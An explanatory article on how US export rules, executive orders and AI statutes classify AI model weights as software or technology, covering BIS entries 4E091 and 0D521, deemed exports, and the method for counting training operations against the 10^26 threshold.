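# How export controls and AI statutes classify model weights

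## What model weights are and what a legal category decides

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Developers store them as files, and anyone who obtains the files can run the model without repeating the training.

Governments regulate these files under laws written for different purposes. US export rules have classified weights as technology. Other instruments treat them as part of a software program or list them as one component of a regulated model, and data protection law raises the question of whether they contain personal data. The category can determine whether a developer needs permission to copy the files, publish them or give other people access to the model.

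### From three numbers to trillions

Current AI models are neural networks, large collections of small units that each do a short piece of arithmetic. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and one further number (the bias), and produces an output that depends on the sum. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives an example of a unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Both weights are 1 and the bias is −1. The unit outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise.

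With these numbers the unit computes the logical function AND, which means the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Changing only the bias, from −1 to 0, makes the same unit compute OR, and the output is then 1 when at least one input is 1.

| Inputs | Sum with bias −1 | Output (AND) | Sum with bias 0 | Output (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
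| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The word "weights" usually includes biases, so this model has three. Infinitely many other sets of three weights would also make it compute AND. But no set makes this single unit compute exclusive OR, where the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. That function needs a different architecture, or arrangement of units. Jurafsky and Martin show one with three units in two layers and nine weights. What a model can do depends on both its architecture and its weights.

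In these examples a person chose the numbers, but a real model's numbers come from training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the rules on exporting civilian items with military uses, describes the process in its export rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Developers write the architecture into computer code, whose outputs are at first largely meaningless. They then feed in large quantities of data, while an algorithm evaluates the outputs and improves them by adjusting the weights.

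A model can have a few thousand weights or a few trillion. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released microgpt, a teaching program with 4,192 weights. He trained it on 32,033 first names so that it could generate new ones, according to the course page *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

### The files of a real model

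A developer who releases a model usually publishes a folder of files. The folder for Mistral AI's *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B*, which has 128 billion parameters, is typical. A configuration file of 1.92 kilobytes, about a page of text, records the architecture. The weights fill three files totaling about 134 gigabytes, roughly one byte per parameter, and the folder holds them twice, in two formats. Smaller files hold the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces (tokens) the model processes. The folder contains no program that runs the model.

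Users install that program separately. The download page for Meta's *Llama-3.1-405B*, a model with 405 billion parameters, gives instructions for using several such programs, including vLLM and Transformers. Meta's license also lists model code, trained weights, and the code for running, training and fine-tuning the model as separate elements of what Meta distributes. (Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose.) A model's folder can also contain code. A copy of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has 96 weight files, which account for nearly all of its 1.56 terabytes, and several small files of Python code.

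Mistral AI and Moonshot AI both store their weights in the safetensors format. *Safetensors*, a page from the AI software project PyTorch, describes such a file as a simple header followed by raw data, with no executable content. Hugging Face's engineers designed the format to replace an older one, pickle, whose files could carry instructions that ran when someone loaded them. Whether a weight file can contain anything executable depends on the format the developer chose.

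A model needs its configuration file, code and trained weights to work. The Transformers package uses the configuration file to build an empty network before it can load any weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) points out that if this file is missing or inconsistent, the model often fails to start, however good its weights are. The code then does the arithmetic, but without trained weights the outputs are meaningless.

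The parts of a model differ in how hard they are to replace. The Bureau of Industry and Security observed that basic architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering. The weights of an advanced model come only from training on vast quantities of data, with thousands of advanced chips, for several months or more. The bureau chose to control weights because a hostile government that had every other part would still be unable to use the model. This argument depends on the weights being hard to produce, so it applies to the most advanced models but not to a small one like microgpt, whose 4,192 weights can be trained on an ordinary computer.

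### The definition in Executive Order 14110

US agencies have taken their definition of model weights from Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Joe Biden issued on October 30, 2023. The order defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter within an AI model" that plays a part in turning what a user puts in into what the model produces.

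President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order that followed, in the Federal Register (2025), defines only the term AI. But the older definition is still quoted in the BIS export rule of January 2025 and in a 2024 report on open-weight models by NTIA, a telecommunications agency within the Commerce Department. The NTIA report also lists different types of weights, including those from the initial training, those that developers save at intermediate checkpoints, and those of fine-tuned models. One project can thus produce many sets of weights, and a law may need to distinguish between them.

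The definition covers even a single number in a model of any size, so a law that regulates weights needs a further test to pick out the models of concern. Executive Order 14110 had such a test for what it called dual-use foundation models. These had to contain at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

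The definition also leaves open whether weights are software, technology or data. It only places them inside an AI model, which the order defines as a component of an information system. An AI system is a wider term in the order and takes in any software, hardware or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI. (The EU AI Act makes much more of the difference between a model and a system.)

### Open-weight and closed-weight models

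Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private. Weights do not run by themselves, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, reserving "open-weight" for models that come with the complete weights and tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

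Access through a hosted service does not show whether a model is open-weight or closed-weight, because companies can host open-weight models too. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well language models operate particle physics software, covered 34 open-weight and eight closed-weight setups. Four of the setups that ran on a hosted service used models whose weights were also available for download.

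A model with open weights is also not necessarily open source in the fuller sense. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses "open source" for the release of the whole production workflow, including source code and training data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) aims for that and releases models, code and datasets, but users must accept a use policy before they download the models. Meta attaches more conditions to Llama 3.1. Users must share their contact information, and a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate license. Laws differ in how many such conditions a release can carry and still count as open.

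### What export controls, AI statutes and data laws are for

Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and knowledge to foreign countries and foreign nationals, mainly to protect national security. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, while preserving US leadership in science and technology. BIS noted that anyone with basic computer technology can store, copy and send model weights, so it would be hard to stop further copies after a single leak. A person who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that developers build in, such as those against helping with weapons.

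AI statutes address the harm that AI can do wherever it runs, including in the developer's own country. Executive Order 14110 was not a statute, but it included aims that such laws commonly share: testing AI systems, reducing their risks before use, and monitoring them afterwards. Legislatures generally pursue these aims by placing duties on businesses that build or supply AI, such as documenting a model, evaluating it or securing it against theft. These duties can all apply to a model that never leaves the country.

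Data laws protect the people the data describes. Executive Order 14110 states that AI makes it easier to extract, link and infer sensitive facts about people's identities, locations and habits, and to re-identify people in data that no longer names them. The order therefore committed the government to ensuring that the collection, use and retention of data are lawful and secure. Developers often train models on text that includes personal information. The difficulty for these laws is whether any of that information remains in the weights. If it does, the duties that apply to personal data may extend to the weight files as well as the training text.

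### The four questions a category answers

When a law places weights in a category, it answers four questions.

1. What object does the law regulate? It may be the weights themselves, a program that includes them, the whole model, or a product that someone builds on the model. The 2025 US export rule picked out the weights, in a new control list entry numbered 4E091.
2. Which act triggers a duty? Possible acts include sending a copy abroad, publishing the files, showing them to a foreign national, and offering the model to customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security required a license to export certain weights, but it placed no new restrictions on access through user applications or application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other companies' programs send requests to a model.
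3. Who owes the duty? It could be the developer, the exporter, the cloud company that stores the files, or a business further down the line that modifies the model or sells a product based on it.
4. Which exemption can openness earn? The bureau left open-weight models out of its 2025 control because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks. In the EU, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, an open-source license may exempt a model from some of the AI Act's duties.

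What a law regulates and which acts trigger its duties depend on each other. If the law regulates a file, the triggers are naturally acts such as copying or sending it. A law about products can attach duties to a sale in which no file changes hands.

### A running example

A hypothetical case can help compare the laws. A US company trains a model with 400 billion parameters, close to the number in Meta's Llama 3.1, on 42 trillion tokens of data. At one byte per parameter, as in Mistral AI's release, the weights would take up about 400 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The number of tokens matters because several laws set their thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations in training, which rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of data.

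The company may do any of the following with the finished weights:

- (a) Post them online. Anyone, in any country, can then download a copy and keep it.
- (b) Copy them to a data center abroad. The file crosses a border, but the company does not offer it to the public.
- (c) Let a foreign engineer in the United States load them. The file stays in the country, and a foreign national works with it directly.
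- (d) Keep them private and sell access over the internet. Customers, who may be anywhere, send in text and receive the model's output, while the weights remain on the company's own servers.

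## Software or technology: testing weights against US export definitions

US export rules apply to the hypothetical company's 400-gigabyte file only if the file is an "item". The Export Control Reform Act, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2020) title, defines an item as a commodity, software or technology. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes under that act, use the same three categories, with different rules for each, so the company has to work out which of the three the file is.

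Each entry on the Commerce Control List, the BIS list of controlled items, has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The number starts with a digit for one of ten subject categories, such as 4 for computers. The letter after it is A, B or C for equipment and materials, D for software and E for technology, so the 2025 entry for frontier weights, 4E091, classes them as technology. BIS could have classed them as software, and the general definitions give some support to either choice.

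### The definitions

The definitions below come from part 772 (*Definitions of Terms*) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's EAR, as it stood in August 2026.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Commodity | "Any article, material, or supply except technology and software" |
| Software | One or more programs or microprograms "fixed in any tangible medium of expression" |
| Program | A "sequence of instructions to carry out a process", in a form that a computer can execute or in one convertible into such a form |
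| Source code | A "convenient expression of one or more processes" that a programming system can turn into executable form |
| Object code | The executable form of source code, after a programming system has compiled it |
| Technology | "Information necessary for" the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item |

A microprogram is a sequence of elementary instructions kept in special storage. Part 772 also lists "model weights", but only with a cross-reference to 4E091.

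The hard drive that holds the weights is a commodity, but the weights themselves are harder to classify. In practice, the choice is between software and technology.

The act and the EAR define technology slightly differently. Under the act, technology "includes" tangible or intangible information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, which leaves room for other things. The EAR use "means" instead, so their definition is closed. BIS therefore has some freedom under the act to widen the definition by changing its rules, but a company can expect it to keep to the EAR's definition until it does.

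The current EAR definition of technology uses "necessary", as the act does, although the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes a further difference in which the EAR use "required" instead. "Required" is a separate, narrower term that limits how much of the technology for a product a list entry controls. It covers only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled level of performance.

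Part 772 illustrates the term "required" with a product that is controlled if it operates at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer using production technologies A, B and C can reach at most 399 MHz. Adding D and E makes 400 MHz possible. All five may be necessary to make the faster product, but only D and E are "required" for it.

### The case for software

The argument that weights are software has four premises:

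1. A working AI model is a program.
2. The weights are part of that program.
3. The developer has fixed them in a file on a tangible medium.
4. A computer executes them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted the first premise in its 2025 rule, when it described AI models as software programs that consist of a series of mathematical operations. The second premise is plausible because a model without trained weights produces largely meaningless output. The third is true of any weight file stored on a drive.

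One objection to the fourth premise is that weights contain no instructions. In the unit that computes AND, the instructions are to multiply, add and compare the sum with zero, while the weights are only the numbers 1, 1 and −1. A processor carries out the instructions and only reads the numbers. The same is true of the weights in a large model's safetensors files. The EAR define a program as a sequence of instructions, and a list of numbers does not obviously qualify, even if the program is useless without it, just as a map is not a program even if navigation software needs it.

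One answer to this objection is that the numbers determine which process the computer carries out. Changing the bias from −1 to 0 makes the computer compute OR instead of AND, although every instruction stays the same. In ordinary software, a programmer would make that change by rewriting an instruction.

A developer can also move the numbers into the instructions. A programmer could write the AND unit as a single line of code that outputs 1 if the first input plus the second input minus 1 is above zero. After compilation, the numbers would be inside the object code. Someone could do the same with microgpt's 4,192 weights. It would be odd if the classification depended on whether the numbers were stored inside the code or separately.

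These answers show that weights and code together are software, but they give less support for classifying a weight file without code as software. The EAR recognize instructions in the form of input data in one narrow field, machine tools, where a "part program" may be "prepared as input data for processing in a computer". But even that definition begins with an ordered set of instructions.

If weights are software, the company must also ask whether they are source code or object code. Neither fits well, but object code seems closer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on a June 2026 order about access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, describes object code as the inscrutable version of a program that the computer executes. However, object code is compiled from source code that a programmer wrote, while weights are produced by training, which adjusts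 numbers. Source code is a "convenient expression" of a process, which hardly describes 400 billion numbers that nobody can read. Weights do resemble source code in one respect, because developers fine-tune a model by changing its weights directly.

### The case for technology

The argument that weights are technology is easier to start, because weights are information and the act covers information in any form. People need the weights to use or produce something, and if that thing is an item, the weights are technology.

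A note in the EAR lists "models" among the forms that technology can take, but the word probably means a representation of something that a person wants to build. It appears between diagrams and formulae, in a list that also includes blueprints, drawings and plans, and Mayer Brown traces its use in the definition back to at least 1996, long before today's AI models. "Tables", which is in the same list, describes weights better, because developers store them as large tables of numbers. But the note describes only the form of the information. To be technology, the information must also be needed to develop, produce or use an item, which a table of football results, for example, is not.

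The main objection is that the law must name the item for which the weights are necessary. Mayer Brown raises it against the June 2026 order, which names no such item. For a weight file, there are four candidates for that item.

The first candidate is the program that runs the model. This program cannot produce useful output without weights, but a program such as vLLM runs many different models, so it does not need any particular set of weights. Such programs are also often public. A note to the definition of "required" refers to technology for commodities or software that are "subject to the EAR", and published software generally is not. A developer's own unpublished program would avoid the publication problem.

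The item could also be the complete model. If a model is a software program, as BIS wrote, then it is an item, and nobody can operate it without its weights. The weights would probably also meet the narrower test of what is "required", because two models can have the same architecture and supporting code and differ only in their weights, which then account for any difference in performance. But the weights are part of the item they are supposed to be information about. An engine needs both pistons and a repair manual, but only the manual is technology for the engine. BIS could reply that weights, unlike pistons, are information, and that nothing in the definition prevents information from being part of the item.

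Weights may also be necessary to make a later model, because fine-tuning starts from existing weights. The EAR treat a modified design as a new item with its own technology, which fits fine-tuning fairly well. The argument applies more naturally to an engineer who plans further training than to one who only wants to run the model.

The last candidate is something outside AI, such as a weapon. BIS warned in 2025 that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting help. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual AI outputs might be technology if they are information necessary to develop items that the EAR regulate. The weights are harder to classify this way because a file that could help produce such an answer does not contain it in readable form. Help that makes a weapon easier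 to build is also not always necessary to build it, and would rarely be "peculiarly responsible" for the result.

The complete model and the later model seem the best of these candidates. If none of them works and weights are not software either, the weights could leave the country without a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Under a note in the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part 734 of the EAR, information that does not meet the definition of technology is generally outside the EAR.

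When a list entry names weights, as 4E091 does, exporters mostly do not have to work out whether weights are software or technology, because BIS has already made that choice. The general definitions matter more when no entry applies, or when BIS writes to a single company without creating an entry.

### What the label changes

In case (b), in which the company copies the weights to a data center abroad, it makes little difference whether they are classified as software or technology. The EAR define an export to include sending either one out of the United States "in any manner".

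An exclusion for encrypted files also treats software and technology alike. Sending or storing either one, if unclassified, is not an export if end-to-end encryption protects it, the encryption meets a US government standard or is equally effective, nobody outside the exchange has the means to decrypt it, and the company does not intentionally store it in Country Group D:5, a list of countries that BIS considers of concern. The company could use this exclusion for an encrypted backup, but it is much less useful for a copy that another company's data center must decrypt and run.

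Case (c) differs because the foreign engineer loads the weights inside the United States. The EAR treat some disclosures of this kind as exports, usually called "deemed exports".

The first step is to determine whether the engineer is a foreign person. Under the act, US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected individuals, such as refugees, are not foreign persons. Loading the weights would therefore raise an export-control question for an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa, but not for one with US permanent residence.

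The company then has to classify the weights. A deemed export is the release or other transfer of "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States, and the rule expressly leaves out object code. The act's own definition of an export also mentions only technology and source code at this point. The consequences for the engineer are as follows:

- If the weights are object code, the deemed-export rule does not apply, whatever the engineer's nationality.
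- If they are software but neither source code nor object code, the rule does not reach them either, because it names only technology and source code.
- If they are source code or technology, the company must treat the release as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. It needs a license if it would need one to send the weights to that country.

A further question is whether loading the weights releases anything. Under the EAR, a release can be an oral or written exchange, or an inspection that "reveals" technology or source code to a foreign person. The present rules date from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which also updated them for electronic storage and cloud computing. The Harvard Law Review essay reports that BIS said at the time that briefly seeing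 an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is merely having potential access to technology.

If the relevant technology is some knowledge that the weights encode, opening the file probably does not reveal it, because an engineer will not learn much from reading the numbers. If the numbers themselves are the technology, as 4E091 implies, opening or copying the file does reveal it. The deemed-export rule also covers "otherwise transferring" technology, so giving the engineer a copy could trigger the rule even if nobody opens the file. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology, and it distinguishes employees who use weights directly from customers who only send prompts.

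The engineer's permissions therefore matter. An engineer who can copy the files effectively has the weights, while one who can only start a job on a server that loads them is closer to a customer with remote access. Remote access raises its own legal questions.

The company needs the same kind of authorization to give someone a password or decryption key as to hand over the technology or software itself, if it knows that doing so would lead to an unauthorized release. In case (c), the need for authorization again depends on the label, because an engineer who may receive object code without a license may also receive the password to it.

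#### License exceptions and foreign products

License exceptions, which allow certain exports without an individual license, also differ between software and technology. One exception, in *Technology and software* (2016) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers both technology and software for operating an item. It also covers bug fixes and mass-market software, but has no equivalent provisions for technology. A developer sending customers corrected weights as a bug fix could consider this exception only if the weights were software. BIS wrote a separate exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, in 2025 for weights under 4E091.

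Classifying weights as software or technology can also affect products that other companies make abroad. The EAR cover foreign software that includes controlled US software, and foreign technology mixed with controlled US technology. In general, this applies only if the US content exceeds 10 or 25 percent of the foreign item's value, depending on the destination. A company that relies on these limits for technology must first file a one-time report.

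Suppose a foreign company builds an app around the US weights. If the weights are software, the app is foreign software that contains US software, and the percentage limits apply as usual. If the weights are technology, the app is foreign software that contains US technology, a combination the rule does not list. The weights would still be of US origin, and the EAR cover US-origin items wherever they are. The company would have difficulty telling which rule applied to the finished app.

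### The 2020 control on software for training neural networks

BIS controlled a type of neural-network software before it addressed model weights. On January 6, 2020, it added entry 0D521 for software that trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type often used to recognize images. The software had to be specially designed to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery (such as satellite pictures) and point clouds (sets of data points in a coordinate system). Exporters needed a license for every country except Canada (Braverman and Wong, 2020, *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology*), and the only license exception was a narrow one for government use.

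The entry was specific. According to Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the software had to do all of the following:

1. Provide a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to create examples of what the network should and should not find.
2. Reduce variation among the positive examples by adjusting their scale, color and rotation.
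3. Train the network to detect the object from the examples.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

The fourth requirement mentions the trained network, but only as something the software uses. A file with the network's weights has no graphical interface and does not train anything, so it would not meet the description by itself. BIS left the technology heading in the same table, 0E521, empty. In 2020, BIS controlled the tool that produces and applies the weights but had no matching entry for the weights as technology. The 2025 entry instead named the weights.

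The two choices are compatible. A program that trains a network clearly contains instructions, but its output need not be a program, just as a document written in a word processor is not a program. The 2020 entry is therefore good evidence that BIS regards training code as software, but it provides little evidence about trained weights.

The control was also temporary. BIS created the 0Y521 series in 2012 for items that deserve control but do not yet have an entry. The "Y" stands for whichever group letter applies. An item stays in the series for one year. BIS can extend this twice, by a year each time, if the US government has proposed the control to an international body such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which member states coordinate export controls. Any longer extension requires the Under Secretary for Industry and Security to find that it serves US national security or foreign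 policy.

BIS used both extensions. According to its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the United States submitted its proposal within the first year, but the pandemic kept the Wassenaar Arrangement from formally meeting in 2020 and limited its discussions in 2021. The second extension ran until January 6, 2023. After that date, unless BIS renewed the entry or moved the software to another entry, the software became EAR99, the class for items subject to the EAR but not on the control list.

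In June 2026, the text of the EAR still showed the 2023 date, and its history listed no amendment after January 2022. The entry therefore appears to have lapsed under its own terms, but it is still in print, so readers can easily mistake it for a current control. In an undated call for proposals on extracting road networks from imagery, the intelligence agency NGA told bidders that it expected 0D521 to apply to the software they would develop.

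BIS could still use the series for AI. Mayer Brown suggested in June 2026 that BIS could place advanced models in it once the agency had identified which technical characteristics caused concern. BIS would then have to choose between 0D521 and 0E521, and that choice would determine whether the deemed-export rule applied to a foreign engineer who received only object code.

### Encryption software

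Encryption software is a precedent for a different solution. For encryption source code and object code, the EAR replace the general definition of an export with a special one. Under that definition, an export takes place when someone sends the software out of the United States, or transfers it within the country to an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country. The definition does not cover showing encryption source code to a foreign engineer at a US company.

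This makes encryption software similar to a commodity, since the main concern with both is where the working product goes. Letting a foreign engineer use a machine in an American laboratory doesn't export the machine, although the engineer may learn controlled technology from it.

The EAR's treatment of books supports the same conclusion. A printed book containing encryption source code is not itself subject to the EAR, but the same code on a computer disk is. A reader could learn the same things from either, but a computer can run the code on the disk almost immediately. The distinction makes much more sense if the purpose is to control what the software can do than if it is to control what people can learn from it.

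That reasoning applies at least as well to weights, since almost all their value lies in running them. A person would learn very little from reading 400 billion weights, which would fill 80 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page.

For encryption software, the special definition also covers making the software available online to people outside the United States without adequate precautions against unauthorized transfers. For some products, these precautions include checking foreign recipients' internet addresses for signs of a government user and having each recipient confirm that the software is not for government use. Separate rules apply to published encryption code.

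A similar definition for weights would settle the cases in the running example. Copying the weights to a data center abroad would be an export. Posting them online without precautions would also be an export, unless an exemption for published files applied. The foreign engineer in case (c) could load them in the United States without a license, as long as the company was not transferring them to a foreign embassy or affiliate. BIS would also no longer need to name another item for which the weights were necessary. But the existing definition applies only to encryption code, so BIS would have to write a new one for weights.

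## The 2025 US export classification for frontier model weights

BIS has no special definition of an export for weights, but in January 2025 it created a control list entry, 4E091, that classed the weights of the most advanced models as technology. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the entry, and it removed the entry on November 19, 2026. Exporters therefore no longer have to follow the terms described here. The terms still show in detail how a government can control weights as an export, and they settle cases (b) and (c) more definitely than the general definitions do.

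### The wording of the entry

The Bureau of Industry and Security published entry 4E091 on January 15, 2025, as part of a rule that dealt mostly with computer chips. Its heading read "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'". A technical note defined parameters as any value learned during training, such as weights and biases. The entry did not apply to the configuration file, the code that runs the model or the training data.

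4E091 would have classified model weights mainly by the number of operations used in training. Unlike Executive Order 14110, it did not consider performance at dangerous tasks, so it would have covered a model with no dangerous abilities if its developer had used enough operations to train it. BIS made exceptions for published weights, some models derived from them, and closed models less capable than the best published one.

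BIS gave two reasons for the control, regional stability and anti-terrorism. It imposed a license requirement for every country on regional stability grounds and a separate one for Iran, Syria and North Korea on anti-terrorism grounds.

### Technology on the list, software in the explanation

BIS called the weights "technology" in several parts of the rule. It headed its explanation of the entry "AI Model Weights Technology Controls". It allowed exporters to ask for confirmation that their "technology" was outside 4E091. It also barred them from using another license exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, to send "technology" in this entry to allied countries. But BIS described AI models as "software programs" in the same document.

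These statements are consistent if the complete model is software and its weights are information necessary to produce or operate it. BIS did not make this distinction explicit, but an exporter could hardly have exploited the omission, because the entry named parameters directly.

The classification had a practical effect because the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code. BIS exempted certain foreign employees from the license requirement for deemed exports of these weights, which would have been pointless if it had regarded weights as object code.

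### Why BIS controlled weights and not architecture or code

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that a hostile government with a model's architecture and code would still need the weights. A government that cannot steal weights may try to train its own model, which BIS wrote takes thousands of advanced chips. The same rule therefore extended the existing controls on those chips, since a control on weights alone would have left foreign developers free to train their own frontier models. Chip controls alone would not have restricted the export of finished weights.

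BIS also considered how much damage a single theft could do. It gave the example of a terrorist organization obtaining the weights of an advanced model, which could give it permanent access to everything the model can do.

The argument is less convincing for companies' unpublished training methods, which BIS also left off the list. BIS attributed part of the lead of closed-weight models to proprietary advances in algorithms, which produce more capability from the same computing power. A rival that learned such a method could train better weights on the chips it already had. BIS required some data centers to protect these methods as strictly as the weights, but 4E091 covered only the weights.

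BIS identified the most advanced models by the amount of computation used to train them, which it treated as a proxy for performance. According to BIS, researchers disagreed about whether it was better to add parameters or data, but broadly agreed that more computation goes with better performance when the architecture is fixed. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models below it were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would have achieved little. Technical experts across the US government expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier.

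As algorithms improve, developers need fewer training operations to reach the same capability, so increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed threshold. BIS acknowledged that better measures might become available and said it would consider them.

### Counting the operations

The count includes the mathematical operations in the initial training and in any later training, such as fine-tuning. It leaves out the work of collecting and curating the data. To show the method, the Bureau of Industry and Security used a network with a single layer, in which every input connects to every output and there are no biases. With I inputs and O outputs, the network has N = I × O weights. The steps are:

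1. The network computes its outputs for one piece of training data (the forward pass). Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations.
2. The training algorithm works back through the network to find out how each weight should change (the backward pass). This takes twice as many operations, or 4N.
3. One piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and D pieces take 6ND.

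A layer with three inputs and two outputs, for example, has six weights. Each piece of data takes 12 operations in the forward pass and 24 in the backward pass, or 36 in all.

In a language model the pieces of data are tokens. The company in the running example trains 400 billion weights on 42 trillion tokens:

6 × 400 billion × 42 trillion = 1.008 × 10²⁶

This exceeds the threshold by less than one percent. With 41 trillion tokens the count would be 9.84 × 10²⁵, and 4E091 would not apply. The company could not avoid the entry by saving the last trillion tokens for fine-tuning, because both stages count. Training a model half the size on twice as much data would not help either, because the operation count would be the same.

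An intermediate checkpoint might have been a way around 4E091. On a plain reading, the entry did not cover a copy of the weights that the company saved after 41 trillion tokens, because training up to that point had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That copy was probably almost as capable as the finished model. The technical notes don't address this case.

For a real model, 6ND is only an approximation. BIS required exporters to count all relevant operations in every layer, but 6ND leaves out arithmetic that involves no weights, such as comparing tokens with one another, which raises the true count. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, and the formula overestimates their count if N includes all the weights. A company this close to the threshold would have needed to count the operations from its own training records.

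### When synthetic data adds to the count

Developers often train a model on synthetic data, which here means text written by another model. If BIS had counted only the final training run, a company could have shifted part of the computation to an earlier model and trained the final model on that model's text.

A technical note required a company to add the operations spent on generating training data if the data was unpublished, a single model had generated it, and training on it made up more than ten percent of the total training operations. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the company had to add the operations spent on training that model as well.

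Suppose the company trains its 400 billion weights on only 40 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Of these tokens, 5 trillion (12.5 percent) come from a model with 200 billion weights, which its developer had trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training that model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Writing the text took about 0.2 × 10²⁵, because generating a token needs only a forward pass. The result depends on what is public:

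| Synthetic data in the training run | Operations added | Total | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 percent, unpublished, from a closed-weight model | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.10 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 12.5 percent, unpublished, from an open-weight model | 0.2 × 10²⁵ | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 12.5 percent, but the text itself is published | None | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 10 percent, unpublished, from a closed-weight model | None | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | No |

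BIS treated different checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of a model as one model, so a company could not stay under ten percent by splitting the data generation among them. If several unpublished models supplied the data, the company added only the training operations of the model that had the most. Each operation counted only once, so if model A helped to train B and C, and both helped to train D, A's operations were added to D's total once.

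### The worldwide license requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security required a license for weights above the threshold, whatever the destination. The requirement covered exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

BIS then made large exceptions for 18 foreign destinations: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS judged that their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and that their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. The United States is also on the list.

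Where a recipient was headquartered mattered more than where its computers were. If the end user or its ultimate parent company was headquartered outside the listed countries, BIS reviewed the application under a presumption of denial, so the applicant had to persuade BIS not to refuse it.

BIS explained this policy inconsistently. In one passage of the preamble, it stated a presumption of denial for every application involving these weights. In another, it stated a presumption of approval for destinations on the list. The regulation itself contained only the presumption of denial for end users based outside the listed countries. The regulation is the better guide because the preamble only explains it.

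### License Exception AIA and its security conditions

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) would have let many transfers proceed without a license application. It allowed a company to send 4E091 weights to any entity headquartered in a listed country. The recipient could not be located in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China, and the storage facility had to meet certain security conditions. No other license exception was available for 4E091.

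In case (b), the company copies its weights to a data center abroad. The answer depends on who receives them and where:

| Recipient | Treatment under 4E091 |
|---|---|
| The company's own data center in France | No individual license if the facility meets the security conditions |
| The company's own data center in Brazil | The same |
| A French company's data center in Brazil | The same |
| A Brazilian company's data center in France | License required, with a presumption of denial |
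| The company's own data center in China | License required, because the exception does not apply there |

The security conditions came from guidelines that BIS had written for large overseas data centers. Operators had until January 15, 2026 to comply with them. They included the following:

- **Building:** No windows in the area that holds the servers, and either a guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.
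- **Computers:** Security controls consistent with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, with a yearly check by an outside assessor. The operator had to store the weights on devices that no other organization used.
- **Staff:** Vetting of everyone with unescorted access. The operator had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau, and to run a program for detecting insider threats.

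The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection that gave access to the weights. This meant working out the rate of output the connection needed for its legitimate purpose and capping it there. If someone could still extract the weights at that rate in six months or less, the connection had to be a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for sending prompts or fine-tuning the model.

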